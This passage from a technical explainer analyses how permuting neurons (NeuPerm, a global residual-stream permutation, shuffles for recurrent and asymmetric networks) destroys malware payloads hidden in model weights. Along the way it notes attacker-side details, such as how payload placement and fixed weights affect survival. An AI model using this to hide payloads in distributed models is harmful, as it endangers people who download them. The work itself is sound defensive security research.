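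The limit shrinks very quickly as the payload grows. For a payload of 1,000 bits, a code that can repair a quarter of them, and a layer with four heads, so that d = 1/4, the second term is exp(−2 × 0.5² × 1,000), or about 10⁻²¹⁷, and the first term is even smaller.

That figure depends on the bits surviving independently. Gilkarov and Dubin argue that they do because each bit occupies a different weight. But NeuPerm moves whole rows or whole heads, so bits in the same row or head either all move or all stay. If the 1,000 bits are all in one of the four heads, they survive together with probability 1/4. Bits in different heads are not quite independent either, because two particular heads both stay in place in 2 of the 24 possible orders, a probability of 1/12 rather than the 1/16 that independence would give.

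The bound also leaves out the reordering within each row that NeuPerm causes in a plain chain of layers. That reordering helps the defender, but it doesn't happen in the query matrices of a Llama model, because the vectors that run through the residual connections keep their order. A head in these matrices is therefore unchanged if the permutation puts it back in its original position.

The proof also counts every moved bit as wrong. An extractor that reads the wrong weight still gets the right bit about half the time by chance, so the attack can succeed with fewer bits in place than the proof requires. For long payloads this loosens the bound but leaves it very small, as long as the code repairs well under half of the errors.

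A more basic problem is that Gilkarov and Dubin state the bound for a "computationally unbounded adversary", but their proof considers only an extractor that reads the payload from its original positions. In their formal game, the adversary chooses the model and the payload, receives the shuffled weights, and has to output the payload. Under a literal reading, the adversary always wins because it already knows the payload. Gilkarov and Dubin presumably meant an extractor that doesn't know the payload. With unlimited computing power, even that extractor could try all 24 orders of four heads or look for clues to the original order in the weights, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

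The bound is therefore reasonable only for payloads whose bits move independently and for extractors that make no attempt to undo the shuffle.

### Four heads and 24 orders

Wood and Stringer found the problem with small groups of heads in practice. They tested TinyLlama, which uses the grouped attention described earlier. NeuPerm can only move each shared set of key and value weights, called a key-value head, together with its queries. TinyLlama has just four key-value heads in each layer, so a layer's attention block has 4! = 24 possible orders.

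Wood and Stringer put each payload into a single matrix: the embedding table, a matrix in an ordinary (MLP) layer, or the query matrix of an attention block. They tested MaleficNet, sign-matching, and payloads of two sizes in low-order bits. They counted a trial as a success if nobody could recover the payload after the shuffle. NeuPerm's success rates were as follows.

| Location of payload | MaleficNet | Low-order bits, small payload | Low-order bits, large payload | Sign-matching |
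|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MLP layer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Query matrix | 77% | 77% | 98% | 98% |

The zeros are expected because NeuPerm doesn't change the embedding table. The query-matrix results follow from counting how many heads each of the 24 orders leaves in place.

| Heads left in place | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| All four | 1 |
| Exactly two | 6 |
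| Exactly one | 8 |
| None | 9 |

No order of the four heads leaves exactly three in place, because the fourth would then have to stay in place too. Six orders leave exactly two in place, because there are six ways to choose the two that stay, and the other two must then swap.

In the trials where the MaleficNet payload survived, at least two of the four heads had stayed in place. This happens in 7 of the 24 possible orders (one that moves no heads and six that swap two), or 29 per cent. The observed survival rate was 23 per cent, and chance can easily produce a difference of this size in 100 trials. Two heads staying in place keeps half of the query matrix in place, which fits the invented example in the previous section, where a payload remained readable with 40 per cent of its weights in place.

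The small low-order-bit payload took up only the first few hundred weights of the matrix, all within the first head, so it survives whenever that head stays in place. The other three heads can be arranged in 6 ways, so the expected survival rate is 6 of the 24 possible orders, or 25 per cent. Wood and Stringer observed 23 per cent. The large payload spanned all four heads and had no error correction, so it survives only if no head moves. This happens in 1 of the 24 orders, or about 4 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the trials.

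For sign-matching, Wood and Stringer scattered the chosen weights at random across the matrix and got the same result as for the large payload. They point out that a supplier who instead used the first suitable weights would get the small payload's higher survival rate. How an attacker arranges a payload can therefore matter more than the hiding method.

NeuPerm did much better in the MLP layers because each has 5,632 inner neurons to shuffle. A payload that fits in one neuron's row still has a 1 in 5,632 chance of ending up in its original position, but 100 trials would be unlikely to include a case where the payload survives this way.

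The problem is smaller in larger models, but it remains. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights has eight key-value heads in each layer. Wood and Stringer calculate that a small payload in the first row of an attention matrix would survive NeuPerm 12.5 per cent of the time, while a payload that needed all eight heads in their original order would survive once in 40,320 attempts.

### One permutation for the whole network

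Watermarking research had already shown how to reorder the remaining weights. In *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) noted that a model's owner can reorder the columns of the embedding table by applying the same permutation throughout the other matrices. They used this general kind of reordering to give each customer a differently arranged but equivalent copy of a model. Wood and Stringer proved that the global permutation preserves the model's function and used it as a defence.

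Their proof follows the vector x that runs through the residual connections. Let P be a permutation matrix of the same width, which is 2,048 in TinyLlama. The defender makes the following changes.

- **Embedding table:** the defender reorders its columns, so each token's vector enters the first block as Px instead of x.
- **Matrices that read from x:** these are the query, key and value matrices and the first two MLP matrices. Each such matrix W becomes WPᵀ. It then computes WPᵀPx = Wx, so the attention heads and the inner neurons receive the same values as before.
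- **Matrices that add to x:** these are the attention block's output matrix and the third MLP matrix. Each such matrix V becomes PV. If its input is y, its result changes from Vy to PVy, which is the same vector in the new order.
- **Normalisation:** before each attention and MLP part, the model divides x by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a stored number. The root mean square doesn't depend on the order of the entries, so the defender only has to reorder the stored numbers.

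With these changes, each residual addition becomes Px + PVy = P(x + Vy), so the vector enters and leaves every block in the same new order. Wood and Stringer repeat this argument for each block to show that the output layer receives the original final vector with its entries reordered by P. The defender changes that layer's matrix U to UPᵀ, which cancels P, so the model produces its original scores, apart from rounding differences.

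Every weight matrix in the model is in the list, so the global permutation applies to all of them. A similar approach ought to protect most of the weights that reordering misses in ResNets, where groups of blocks share one order of channels, but Wood and Stringer worked only on language models.

One refinement combines the global permutation with local ones that shuffle the inner neurons of each MLP layer separately. The global permutation alone is enough against older hiding methods, but the local ones are necessary against payloads stored in the order of the neurons. The two kinds of permutation don't interfere, because one reorders a matrix's rows and the other its columns.

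The other refinement deals with items that return to their original places by chance. A random permutation of any size leaves one item in place on average, and has about a 63 per cent chance of leaving at least one. A random reordering of TinyLlama's 2,048 embedding columns would therefore typically leave a column or so in place, which could be enough for a very small payload. Wood and Stringer instead use derangements, which are permutations that move every item. They draw random permutations until they get one. This means discarding most draws, but each draw takes very little time compared with the rest of the process.

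With the global permutation, their method moved all of TinyLlama's weights and destroyed the payload in every trial of every combination of hiding method and location in the table above. Protecting the query matrix no longer depends on the order of its four heads, because the derangement moves each of its weights to a different column.

### Biases and experts

Wood and Stringer had to extend their basic method for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, because the global permutation doesn't fully cover two of the models' features.

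The model's attention blocks have biases, which many language models leave out. The query, key and value biases apply inside the attention heads, and their entries don't correspond to entries of the vector x, so reordering x doesn't move them. The entries of the output matrix's bias do correspond to entries of x, so they move when x is reordered.

GPT-OSS also replaces each MLP layer with a set of smaller networks called experts, 32 per layer in the 20-billion-weight version. A small layer called the router scores the experts for each token and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. The router has one bias per expert, and the global permutation doesn't move these biases either.

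Wood and Stringer reach the router biases by shuffling the experts and reordering the router's rows and biases to match. Each expert keeps its own score, so the router picks the same experts and gives them the same importance. They reach the attention biases by shuffling the key-value heads, as well as the query heads inside each group. They also shuffle each expert's inner neurons separately. They prove that these steps together move every array of weights in the model without changing the model's function.

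Experiments on GPT-OSS measured how much the shuffles changed its outputs, but the destruction of MaleficNet, low-order-bit and sign-matching payloads was tested only on TinyLlama. The case for full protection in GPT-OSS therefore rests on the algebra. Reordering the eight key-value heads is the only protection for the key and value biases. These biases are far smaller than the matrices, so they could hold only a small payload.

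### Full coverage does not mean many possible orders

Coverage shows whether a defence moves a weight, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to work out where the weight went. That difficulty depends partly on the number of possible orders, measured here in bits as in the first section.

| What the defender reorders | Number of items | Uncertainty about the order |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value heads in one TinyLlama layer | 4 | 4.6 bits |
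| Key-value heads in one layer of Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 15.3 bits |
| Experts in one layer of GPT-OSS 20B | 32 | 118 bits |
| Embedding columns in TinyLlama | 2,048 | 19,580 bits |
| Inner neurons in one TinyLlama MLP layer | 5,632 | about 62,000 bits |

NeuPerm would move every weight in a query matrix if it drew a derangement of the key-value heads, an order that leaves no head in its original place. An extractor that read the original positions would then find nothing. But only nine of the 24 possible orders of four heads are derangements, which reduces the uncertainty from 4.6 bits to 3.2. A payload confined to one head could be in only three places instead of four. Derangements protect against an extractor that reads fixed positions but make the search slightly easier for one that tries different orders. With 2,048 columns, the loss is about 1.4 bits out of 19,580, which makes no practical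 difference.

A defender could increase the number of possible orders for an attention block by also shuffling the weights inside each head. Fernandez and colleagues show that this is possible for queries and keys in some models, but not in those with rotary embeddings, which include the Llama family. Rotary embeddings encode word order by rotating particular pairs of entries in each query and key by different angles, so the entries aren't interchangeable. Verma and Elbayad point out that the value weights don't have to follow the same order as the queries and keys within a head, so they can be shuffled separately. Neither NeuPerm nor Wood and Stringer's method does this.

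The 19,580 bits for TinyLlama's embedding columns come from a single permutation shared by the whole network. An attacker who worked out this permutation from one matrix could undo it in all the others, leaving only the local shuffles. Wood and Stringer's standard method adds no local shuffle to TinyLlama's query matrices, so undoing the shared permutation would return every weight in them to its original place.

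## What gives a network few parameter symmetries?

A supplier who knows about these defences could try to evade them with a network whose neurons cannot be reordered without changing its output, as Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledged. Networks close to this description have existed since 2024. Researchers built them to study how symmetries affect training and to make trained models easier to combine, not to hide data.

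### Two sources of symmetry

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) traces the parameter symmetries of ordinary networks to the pattern of connections between neurons and to the nonlinearity, the function (such as ReLU) that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

The first source is visible when the network is drawn as a graph with a dot for each neuron and an arrow for each weight. An automorphism of this graph is a relabelling of the dots that keeps the inputs and outputs in place and leaves the set of arrows unchanged. In an ordinary layer, every neuron has an arrow from each neuron in the previous layer and to each neuron in the next. Swapping the labels of any two neurons in the layer is therefore an automorphism, and each such relabelling corresponds to a permutation symmetry.

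The second source is equivariance. A nonlinearity s is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output, so that s(Ax) = Bs(x) for some invertible matrices A and B. As with reordering neurons, the weights AW₁ and W₂B⁻¹ then give the same output as W₁ and W₂, because B⁻¹ cancels B. With ReLU, A and B can be the same permutation. They can also multiply each neuron's value by a positive number, which gives the rescaling symmetry described in the first section.

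A permutation symmetry requires neurons with interchangeable connections and a nonlinearity that treats those neurons alike. A designer can therefore remove the symmetry by changing either the connections or the nonlinearity.

Ordinary networks have many parameter symmetries. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) describes a program that reads a model's code and finds the sets of channels that can be reordered independently. It found 12 sets in ResNet18 and 301 in GPT-2 Small, an older language model with 12 blocks of 12 attention heads. One of the 301 sets consists of the channels shared by all the residual connections. Each block adds one set for its inner neurons and two for each head, which makes 1 + 12 × (1 + 2 × 12) = 301.

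### Why researchers remove symmetries

One reason to want few parameter symmetries is model merging, which averages the weights of separately trained networks. Networks that start from different random weights often learn similar features but store them in different neurons. Averaging position by position then mixes unrelated features, and the merged network usually performs badly. Git Re-Basin, a 2023 method, first reorders one network's neurons to match the other's. This step might be unnecessary if neurons could not swap places without changing the network's output.

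Symmetries also interfere with Bayesian training, which estimates a probability distribution over the weights instead of finding a single best set. A common shortcut approximates this distribution with a bell curve, which has one peak. The true distribution has at least one peak for every symmetry, so the approximation is poor.

Other researchers study the loss landscape, which is how a network's error, or loss, changes as its weights change. Much of the landscape's complexity might come from equivalent copies of the same solution. Testing this requires comparing ordinary networks with similar ones that lack the symmetries, which was the main purpose of Lim and colleagues' work.

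### Fixing some of the weights

Their first design, the W-asymmetric network, changes the pattern of connections. In each layer, the designer chooses some of every neuron's incoming weights, sets them to random values and never trains them. The layer's weights are

W′ = M⊙W + (1 − M)⊙F,

where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. W holds the trainable weights and F the fixed values. The mask M has a 1 wherever a weight is trainable and a 0 wherever it is fixed, and no two of its rows are the same.

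Take three neurons with three inputs each and the masks 110, 101 and 011. The letters below stand for trainable weights.

| Neuron | Mask | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | a | b | 2 (fixed) |
| 2 | 101 | c | −1 (fixed) | d |
| 3 | 011 | 3 (fixed) | e | f |

Swapping neurons 1 and 2 would change the first row to c, −1, d and the second row to a, b, 2. But the first row's third weight is fixed at 2 and the second row's second weight is fixed at −1, so the swap works only if d equals 2 and b equals −1. Training is extremely unlikely to produce exactly those values, so in practice the neurons can't be swapped.

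Lim and colleagues prove that if no two rows of any mask are the same and every row contains at least one 1, the network's graph has no automorphism except the one that moves nothing. The proof starts from the inputs, which have to stay in order. Since the first layer's mask has no repeated rows, reordering that layer's neurons would change the mask, so they have to stay in place too. The same argument then applies to each later layer in turn.

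Starting from the inputs is essential because the mask pattern blocks reordering only when something earlier in the network has already fixed the order of the inputs. In the example above, swapping neurons 1 and 2 and also swapping the second and third inputs gives back the same three masks.

The theorem covers fully connected networks that have no biases and whose fixed weights are all zero, which amounts to deleting those connections. Lim and colleagues did not prove it for the non-zero fixed weights they used in practice. They also point out that, with ReLU and similar activation functions, a four-layer W-asymmetric network can reproduce any ordinary two-layer network of suitable size, so it has at least as many equivalent sets of weights as the smaller network. More than one set of weights can therefore give the same function even when the network's graph has no automorphisms.

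In all these results, M and F count as part of the architecture. Training never changes them, and Lim and colleagues averaged only pairs of networks with the same M and F. The networks lack permutation symmetries only as long as the fixed values stay where they are, which matters for whether such a network could protect a payload.

### A nonlinearity that mixes neurons

The second design, the σ-asymmetric network, leaves all the weights trainable and replaces the nonlinearity with

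s(x) = sigmoid(Fx)⊙x.

Lim and colleagues' FiGLU (fixed gated linear unit) function multiplies each neuron's value by a "gate" between 0 and 1. A sigmoid function computes the gate from the values of all the neurons in the layer, using a random matrix F that never changes.

With two neurons and F = [[1, −1], [2, 0.5]], the inputs (1, 2) give outputs of about (0.27, 1.91). Swapping the inputs to (2, 1) gives about (1.46, 0.99). With ReLU, the swap would only swap the two outputs, and the next layer could compensate for that.

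Two results support this design. The first concerns two-layer networks with square, invertible weight matrices. If the nonlinearity has no linear equivariance, two such networks compute the same function only if their weights are identical. The second is that FiGLU, with probability 1 over the random choice of F, has no equivariance that permutes neurons or rescales them individually. This doesn't establish that FiGLU meets the first result's condition, because it rules out only two kinds of linear equivariance. Lim and colleagues also have no equivalent of the first result for deeper networks.

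### How many weights to fix, and how large

Fixing more weights makes neurons easier to tell apart but leaves fewer weights to train. Lim and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide W-asymmetric network can still approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if the number of fixed weights per neuron grows more slowly than the fourth root of the layer's width. In experiments they fixed far more than this suggests. Their network for recognising handwritten digits had layers of 512 neurons, for which the fourth root is less than 5, and they fixed 64 incoming weights per neuron in most layers. Fixing weights reduced the number of trainable weights by about 11 per cent in this network and about 6 per cent in a wide ResNet.

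The size of the fixed weights was very important, because smaller values did less to separate the neurons. Lim and colleagues drew the fixed weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of up to 2, whereas trained weights typically had a standard deviation of about 0.03.

In image networks, the designer can fix individual entries inside each filter or the whole filter that connects one channel to another. Lim and colleagues found that both methods worked. Fixing only the biases did not work. In a narrow ResNet, it made the neurons no easier to match across networks than in the ordinary version.

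### Results with asymmetric networks

Lim and colleagues' main test measured how badly a network performs when its weights are the average of two trained networks' weights. If the two sets of weights are θ₁ and θ₂ and L is the loss on test data, the midpoint loss barrier is

L(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)].

A barrier near zero means that the averaged network does about as well as the two originals.

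| Network and task | Ordinary | Ordinary, after Git Re-Basin | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.188 | −0.006 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet eight times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, paper citations | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

In wide ResNets, W-asymmetry almost eliminated the barrier, while σ-asymmetry removed less than half of it. W-asymmetric networks also did better than ordinary networks that Git Re-Basin had aligned, possibly because Git Re-Basin doesn't always find the best order. The result for the narrow ResNet is less certain, since its barrier of 0.934 had a standard deviation of 0.72.

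Another experiment measured the training loss along the straight line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights. The loss fell all the way along this line in 26 per cent of ordinary ResNets, 87 per cent of σ-asymmetric networks and all 300 W-asymmetric ones. The Bayesian results were more mixed. An ordinary 16-layer fully connected network failed to train, reaching 13.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its W-asymmetric version reached 55.2 per cent. For a 20-layer ResNet on the same task, W-asymmetry made no difference to the final accuracy.

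Ordinary ResNets trained faster, however, taking an average of 11 epochs to reach 70 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the most strongly asymmetric versions took up to 72. In a collection of 10,000 small ResNets of each kind, trained with varied settings, the ordinary ones averaged 73.8 per cent test accuracy and the W-asymmetric ones 64.0 per cent. The asymmetric networks had 22 per cent fewer trainable weights, which may explain part of the gap.

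Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of symmetries may not be the only cause of these differences. Large fixed weights could change how a network trains for other reasons.

Chernov and Novitskij (2025), in *The Empirical Impact of Reducing Symmetries on the Performance of Deep Ensembles*, looked for a more practical benefit by averaging networks' outputs, which is more common than averaging their weights. They trained 64 ordinary and 64 W-asymmetric networks on five datasets, including house prices and handwritten digits, and fixed only two to four weights per neuron in the W-asymmetric ones. They then compared ensembles of 2 to 64 networks. The W-asymmetric ensembles improved more with each increase in size and tended to end up more accurate than the ordinary ones, even though a single W-asymmetric network was sometimes worse than a single ordinary one.

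They found no clear benefit in mixtures of experts, the type of design GPT-OSS uses. The W-asymmetric versions tended to do better on four of the five datasets, but the differences were small, and adding more experts may have caused overfitting.

### Removing symmetries from the training loss

*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) addresses the problem of networks getting stuck during training. If two neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, training adjusts them identically, so they remain copies and the network behaves like a smaller one. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, makes this worse because it tends to pull networks towards such states.

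Their method, syre, adds a random offset θ₀ to the weights and keeps it fixed during training. If ℓ is the original loss, the new loss is

ℓ(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the weight decay. Swapping two neurons is a kind of reflection, and its mirror is the set of weights for which the two neurons are identical. The offset moves these mirrors away from the point that weight decay favours. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the new loss has no reflection symmetries with probability 1. Rotations need an extra step, because they bring in infinitely many reflections at once. For these cases, the researchers make the weight decay slightly different for each weight.

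The syre paper criticises Lim and colleagues' method because its proof covers only permutations in fully connected layers, whereas syre works on any architecture, even if its symmetries are unknown. But syre's guarantee applies to the training loss, including the weight-decay penalty, and not to the network's output. The paper points out that shifting the weights does not remove any symmetry by itself. An equivalent version of syre leaves the network unchanged and uses weight decay to pull the weights towards a random point instead of zero. Adding the offset to a finished syre model's weights therefore gives an ordinary network, whose neurons can be reordered without changing its output.

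### A matter of degree

In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) showed that one formula, F + D⊙W, covers several ways of breaking symmetries. W again holds the trainable weights, and F and D are fixed.

| Method | F | D |
|---|---|---|
| W-asymmetric network | Random at the fixed positions, 0 elsewhere | 0 at the fixed positions, 1 elsewhere |
| syre | Random everywhere | Close to 1 everywhere |
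| Linear residual connection | Identity matrix | 1 everywhere |
| Sparse network | 0 everywhere | 0 where a connection is missing, 1 elsewhere |

Residual connections appear in the table because they add each input to the output in the same position, which limits what NeuPerm can shuffle. Lim and colleagues' theorem covers sparse networks, in which many connections are missing.

Formally breaking a network's symmetries may have little effect in practice, because the network receives only certain kinds of input. For example, suppose two pixels always have the same brightness. Neuron 1 receives only the first pixel and multiplies it by w, and neuron 2 receives only the second and multiplies it by v. Their masks differ, so the graph has no automorphism. But if we swap w and v, the neurons swap outputs on every image that occurs, and if we also swap their outgoing weights, the network's output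 stays the same. The two versions would differ only on images where the pixels had different brightnesses.

If fixed weights of 2 for neuron 1 and −1 for neuron 2 replace the missing connections, the neurons compute (w + 2)t and (v − 1)t. They can still swap roles, but only if their trainable weights become v − 3 and w + 3. If w is 0.1 and v is 0.2, the new weights are −2.8 and 3.1, and the sum of their squares rises from 0.05 to about 17. Training tends to favour small weights, so it would rarely produce the second arrangement.

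Bürgin and colleagues call the smallest weights that a neuron needs for a given function its realisation cost, and they measure symmetry breaking by how much this cost rises when neurons exchange roles. When the fixed weights are large, the rise depends mainly on how far apart the neurons' fixed weights are, counting only differences that affect the inputs that occur. For m neurons and inputs that vary in k independent directions, the smallest gap between any two neurons is, apart from constant factors, at least

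σ√k · m^(−2/k),

where σ is the typical size of the fixed weights. With 64 neurons, the last factor is about 0.016 for k = 2, 0.35 for k = 8 and 0.77 for k = 32. When the data is simple, a wide layer is therefore likely to contain neurons that can exchange roles cheaply.

Experiments on artificial data with 64-neuron layers fitted this prediction. Averaging two W-asymmetric networks reduced accuracy by 46.4 percentage points for k = 2, 15.7 points for k = 8 and 6.1 points for k = 32.

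Bürgin and colleagues also tested masks with fixed weights of zero. On handwritten digits, averaging two such networks worked as badly as averaging two ordinary ones. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's helped both kinds about equally. Lim and colleagues' theorem covers these masked networks, but removing their symmetries made little practical difference. Masks alone can work when a few raw inputs carry most of the variation, because a neuron then cannot make up for a missing input by using others. The σ-asymmetric networks also did poorly. Matching their neurons in the original order worked no better than matching them at random.

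Larger fixed weights are only a partial solution. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the fixed weights dominate the trainable ones, a two-layer network stays close to its random starting features and can't learn some functions well. In a vision transformer (an image classifier built from attention blocks), fixed weights with a standard deviation of 1 made averaging work better, but the averaged network was still much less accurate than the originals. A standard deviation of 2 made the transformer harder to train.

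These near-equivalent arrangements are not strict parameter symmetries, because they change the network's output on some inputs. Reaching them can also involve changing the weights' values as well as their order.

### Other symmetries that may remain

Permutations are only one kind of parameter symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many others.

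| Kind | Where it occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Layers followed by batch normalisation | Doubling all of a channel's incoming weights has no effect, because normalisation divides the result by its own spread |
| Sign flip | Networks that use tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) | Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights |
| Rotation | Queries and keys inside an attention head | Turning (1, 0) and (1, 1) by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the product that attention uses is 1 both times |
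| Translation | Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged |

The rotation example is a special case, because any invertible matrix can transform the queries in a basic attention head as long as a matching one transforms the keys. Rotary embeddings restrict these transformations, as they do permutations.

ReLU networks can also have symmetries that are hard to list in advance. A neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every input when a = 0 and b is either 0 or −1, yet no reordering or rescaling turns one pair into the other. Mathematicians have proved that permutations and sign flips account for every equivalent set of weights in some tanh networks, but a comparable result for ReLU networks holds only under extra conditions.

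Asymmetric networks can keep some of these symmetries. If the fixed weights of a W-asymmetric ReLU network are zero, rescaling a neuron's weights leaves every zero unchanged, so the network keeps all its scaling symmetries even though it has no permutation symmetries. Lim and colleagues believe that non-zero fixed weights remove scaling symmetries, because rescaling would change those weights, but they have not proved this. Bürgin and colleagues suspect that fixing individual weights in the vision transformer left some of the symmetries within and between attention heads intact.

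## Would a payload in a network with few symmetries survive?

Gilkarov and Dubin write that if an attacker chooses an architecture with no layer that NeuPerm can permute, the defence does nothing, and S, the probability that the attacker recovers the payload, equals 1. Their examples are a sequential model with tied weights (the same weights used in several places) and "certain RNNs" (recurrent neural networks). Elsewhere they also mention networks designed to have fewer parameter symmetries, but they play down the danger because such models "are not popular".

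S = 1 also requires that nothing else disturb the payload, and a little noise would still ruin data in low-order bits. The claim has three other premises: that such networks exist, that a defender cannot reorder their neurons, and that people will download them. Gilkarov and Dubin question only the third, but their examples also give reason to doubt the first two.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the standard version, the state h and the output y at step t are

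hₜ = s(Wₕhₜ₋₁ + Wₓxₜ + b) and yₜ = Wᵧhₜ.

The hidden neurons' outputs feed back into the hidden layer one step later, so the recurrent weight matrix Wₕ has both a row and a column for every hidden neuron. Reordering only the rows would send the returning values to the wrong weights. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) points out that the rows and columns need the same permutation. The defender therefore applies the permutation matrix P by replacing Wₕ with PWₕPᵀ, Wₓ with PWₓ, b with Pb and Wᵧ with WᵧPᵀ.

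*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023), which combines control networks trained on different robots, includes a proof that this kind of reordering preserves the function. Suppose the shuffled network's state at one step is Phₜ₋₁, the original state in the new order. Its next state is

s(PWₕPᵀPhₜ₋₁ + PWₓxₜ + Pb) = s(P(Wₕhₜ₋₁ + Wₓxₜ + b)) = Phₜ.

The state starts as all zeros, which reordering doesn't change, so the two networks' states differ only in order at every step. The output is WᵧPᵀPhₜ = Wᵧhₜ, as before. If a network has learned a different starting state, the defender has to reorder that too.

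LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, have four gates that control what each neuron stores and passes on. Each gate has input weights, recurrent weights and biases, so each layer has twelve arrays. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) notes that reordering hidden neurons doesn't change a network's computation, and applies this to LSTMs. The gates combine their values entry by entry, so all twelve arrays have to follow the same new order.

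This shuffle moves nearly every weight in Wₕ. The weight in row i and column j stays in place only if neurons i and j both do. A random permutation leaves two weights in place on average, whatever the size of the matrix. With 512 neurons, that is two out of 262,144. A derangement, which is a permutation that moves every neuron, leaves no weight in place.

Gilkarov and Dubin don't name a recurrent network that lacks the symmetry. A payload in an ordinary recurrent network would survive their published method, but only because they implemented it for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers and not for recurrent ones.

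### Tied weights

A sequential model with tied weights might use a matrix A to bring the input in, apply the same square matrix W many times, and then use a matrix B to produce the output. This is a recurrent network that receives input only at the start, so the same algebra applies. The defender changes A to PA, W to PWPᵀ and B to BPᵀ.

Tying is an obstacle if W also has to receive the input and produce the output, with no A or B to absorb the change. If the original network computes f(x), replacing W with PWPᵀ gives a network that computes Pf(Pᵀx). The new network needs its inputs, and returns its outputs, in a different order, so it is no use if the positions stand for particular pixels or classes. This may be the kind of model Gilkarov and Dubin had in mind. The defender can still reorder the input before it enters the network and restore the order of the output afterwards, which adds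 two steps however many layers the network has.

Tied weights in language models cause less trouble. Many of these models use one table as both the embedding table and the output layer. Wood and Stringer's global permutation reorders the columns of both in the same way, so a single shuffled table can still serve as both.

### Relabelling an asymmetric network

The asymmetric networks of the previous section are a harder case because their designers built them so that neurons would not be interchangeable. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023) proves that every automorphism of a network's graph leaves the network's function unchanged, and Lim and colleagues set out to remove those automorphisms.

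An automorphism moves a network's weights but keeps its architecture the same. A defender who accepts a different architecture doesn't need an automorphism. They can move each neuron together with everything that distinguishes it from the others, and the network will still compute the same function.

In a W-asymmetric network, a layer's full weights are W′ = M⊙W + (1 − M)⊙F, where M is the mask and F holds the fixed values. Matching entries still match after the same rows of both matrices have moved, so P(M⊙W) = (PM)⊙(PW), and therefore

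PW′ = (PM)⊙(PW) + (1 − PM)⊙(PF).

The right-hand side has the same form as the original layer, with mask PM and fixed values PF. The next layer compensates as usual by reordering its columns, including those of its own mask and fixed values.

The three-neuron example from the previous section shows this with numbers in place of the letters. The fixed weights are in bold, and the defender swaps neurons 1 and 2.

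| Place in the layer | Original weights in | Original weight out | New weights in | New weight out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, **2** | 1 | 2, **−1**, 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, **−1**, 1 | 3 | 1, 1, **2** | 1 |
| 3 | **3**, 1, −1 | −2 | **3**, 1, −1 | −2 |

For the input (1, 1, 1), the original neurons compute 4, 2 and 3, and the output is 4·1 + 2·3 − 3·2 = 4. After the swap they compute 2, 4 and 3, and the output is still 2·3 + 4·1 − 3·2 = 4. The swap was impossible in the previous section only because the 2 and the −1 had to stay in place.

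This doesn't contradict Lim and colleagues' theorem, which holds M and F constant, because a defender can reorder both. Reordering a mask's rows and columns leaves its rows distinct, so the relabelled network has no automorphisms either.

A finished network doesn't need M and F as separate objects, because their purpose is to control which weights training can change. A defender can calculate W′ once, save it as an ordinary layer and shuffle it like any other.

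Conversely, a supplier could take an ordinary trained model, choose a different set of weights in each neuron and declare them fixed at their present values. The model would then fit the definition of a W-asymmetric network, but its numbers would be unchanged and shuffling its neurons would have the same effect as before.

The same argument applies to the other designs that Bürgin and colleagues describe with the formula F + D⊙W, because P(F + D⊙W) = PF + (PD)⊙(PW). For a residual connection, F is the identity matrix, and the result depends on whether the defender reorders inputs and outputs in the same way. If so, P(I + W)Pᵀ = I + PWPᵀ, which leaves the connection unchanged. This is why Wood and Stringer's global permutation works. If the inputs and outputs have different orders, the identity matrix becomes a permutation matrix, which is equivalent to inserting a reordering step on the residual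 connection.

The σ-asymmetric network needs one more change. Its nonlinearity is s(x) = sigmoid(Fx)⊙x. If the defender replaces F with PFPᵀ, the new nonlinearity s′ gives

s′(Px) = sigmoid(PFPᵀPx)⊙Px = P(sigmoid(Fx)⊙x) = Ps(x).

The shuffled layer therefore produces the original values in the new order, and the next layer can compensate. The previous section used F = [[1, −1], [2, 0.5]], which turns (1, 2) into about (0.27, 1.91). Swapping F's rows and columns gives [[0.5, 2], [−1, 1]], which turns (2, 1) into about (1.91, 0.27).

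These results follow directly from the definitions. No one appears to have published an attempt to hide a payload in an asymmetric network and then destroy it by reordering. Lim and colleagues did not consider hidden data, and neither of the 2025 defences was tested on such networks, nor was Wood and Stringer's. An experiment would mainly check the software and the rounding errors, since the algebra leaves little doubt about the function the network computes.

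The algebra doesn't show whether an attacker could work out the neurons' original order. A defender can still reorder the neurons in a W-asymmetric network, but the attacker may find the original order easier to recover than in an ordinary network. The supplier knows the fixed values in advance, and those values move with their neurons, so they could act as labels that make the neurons easier to recognise.

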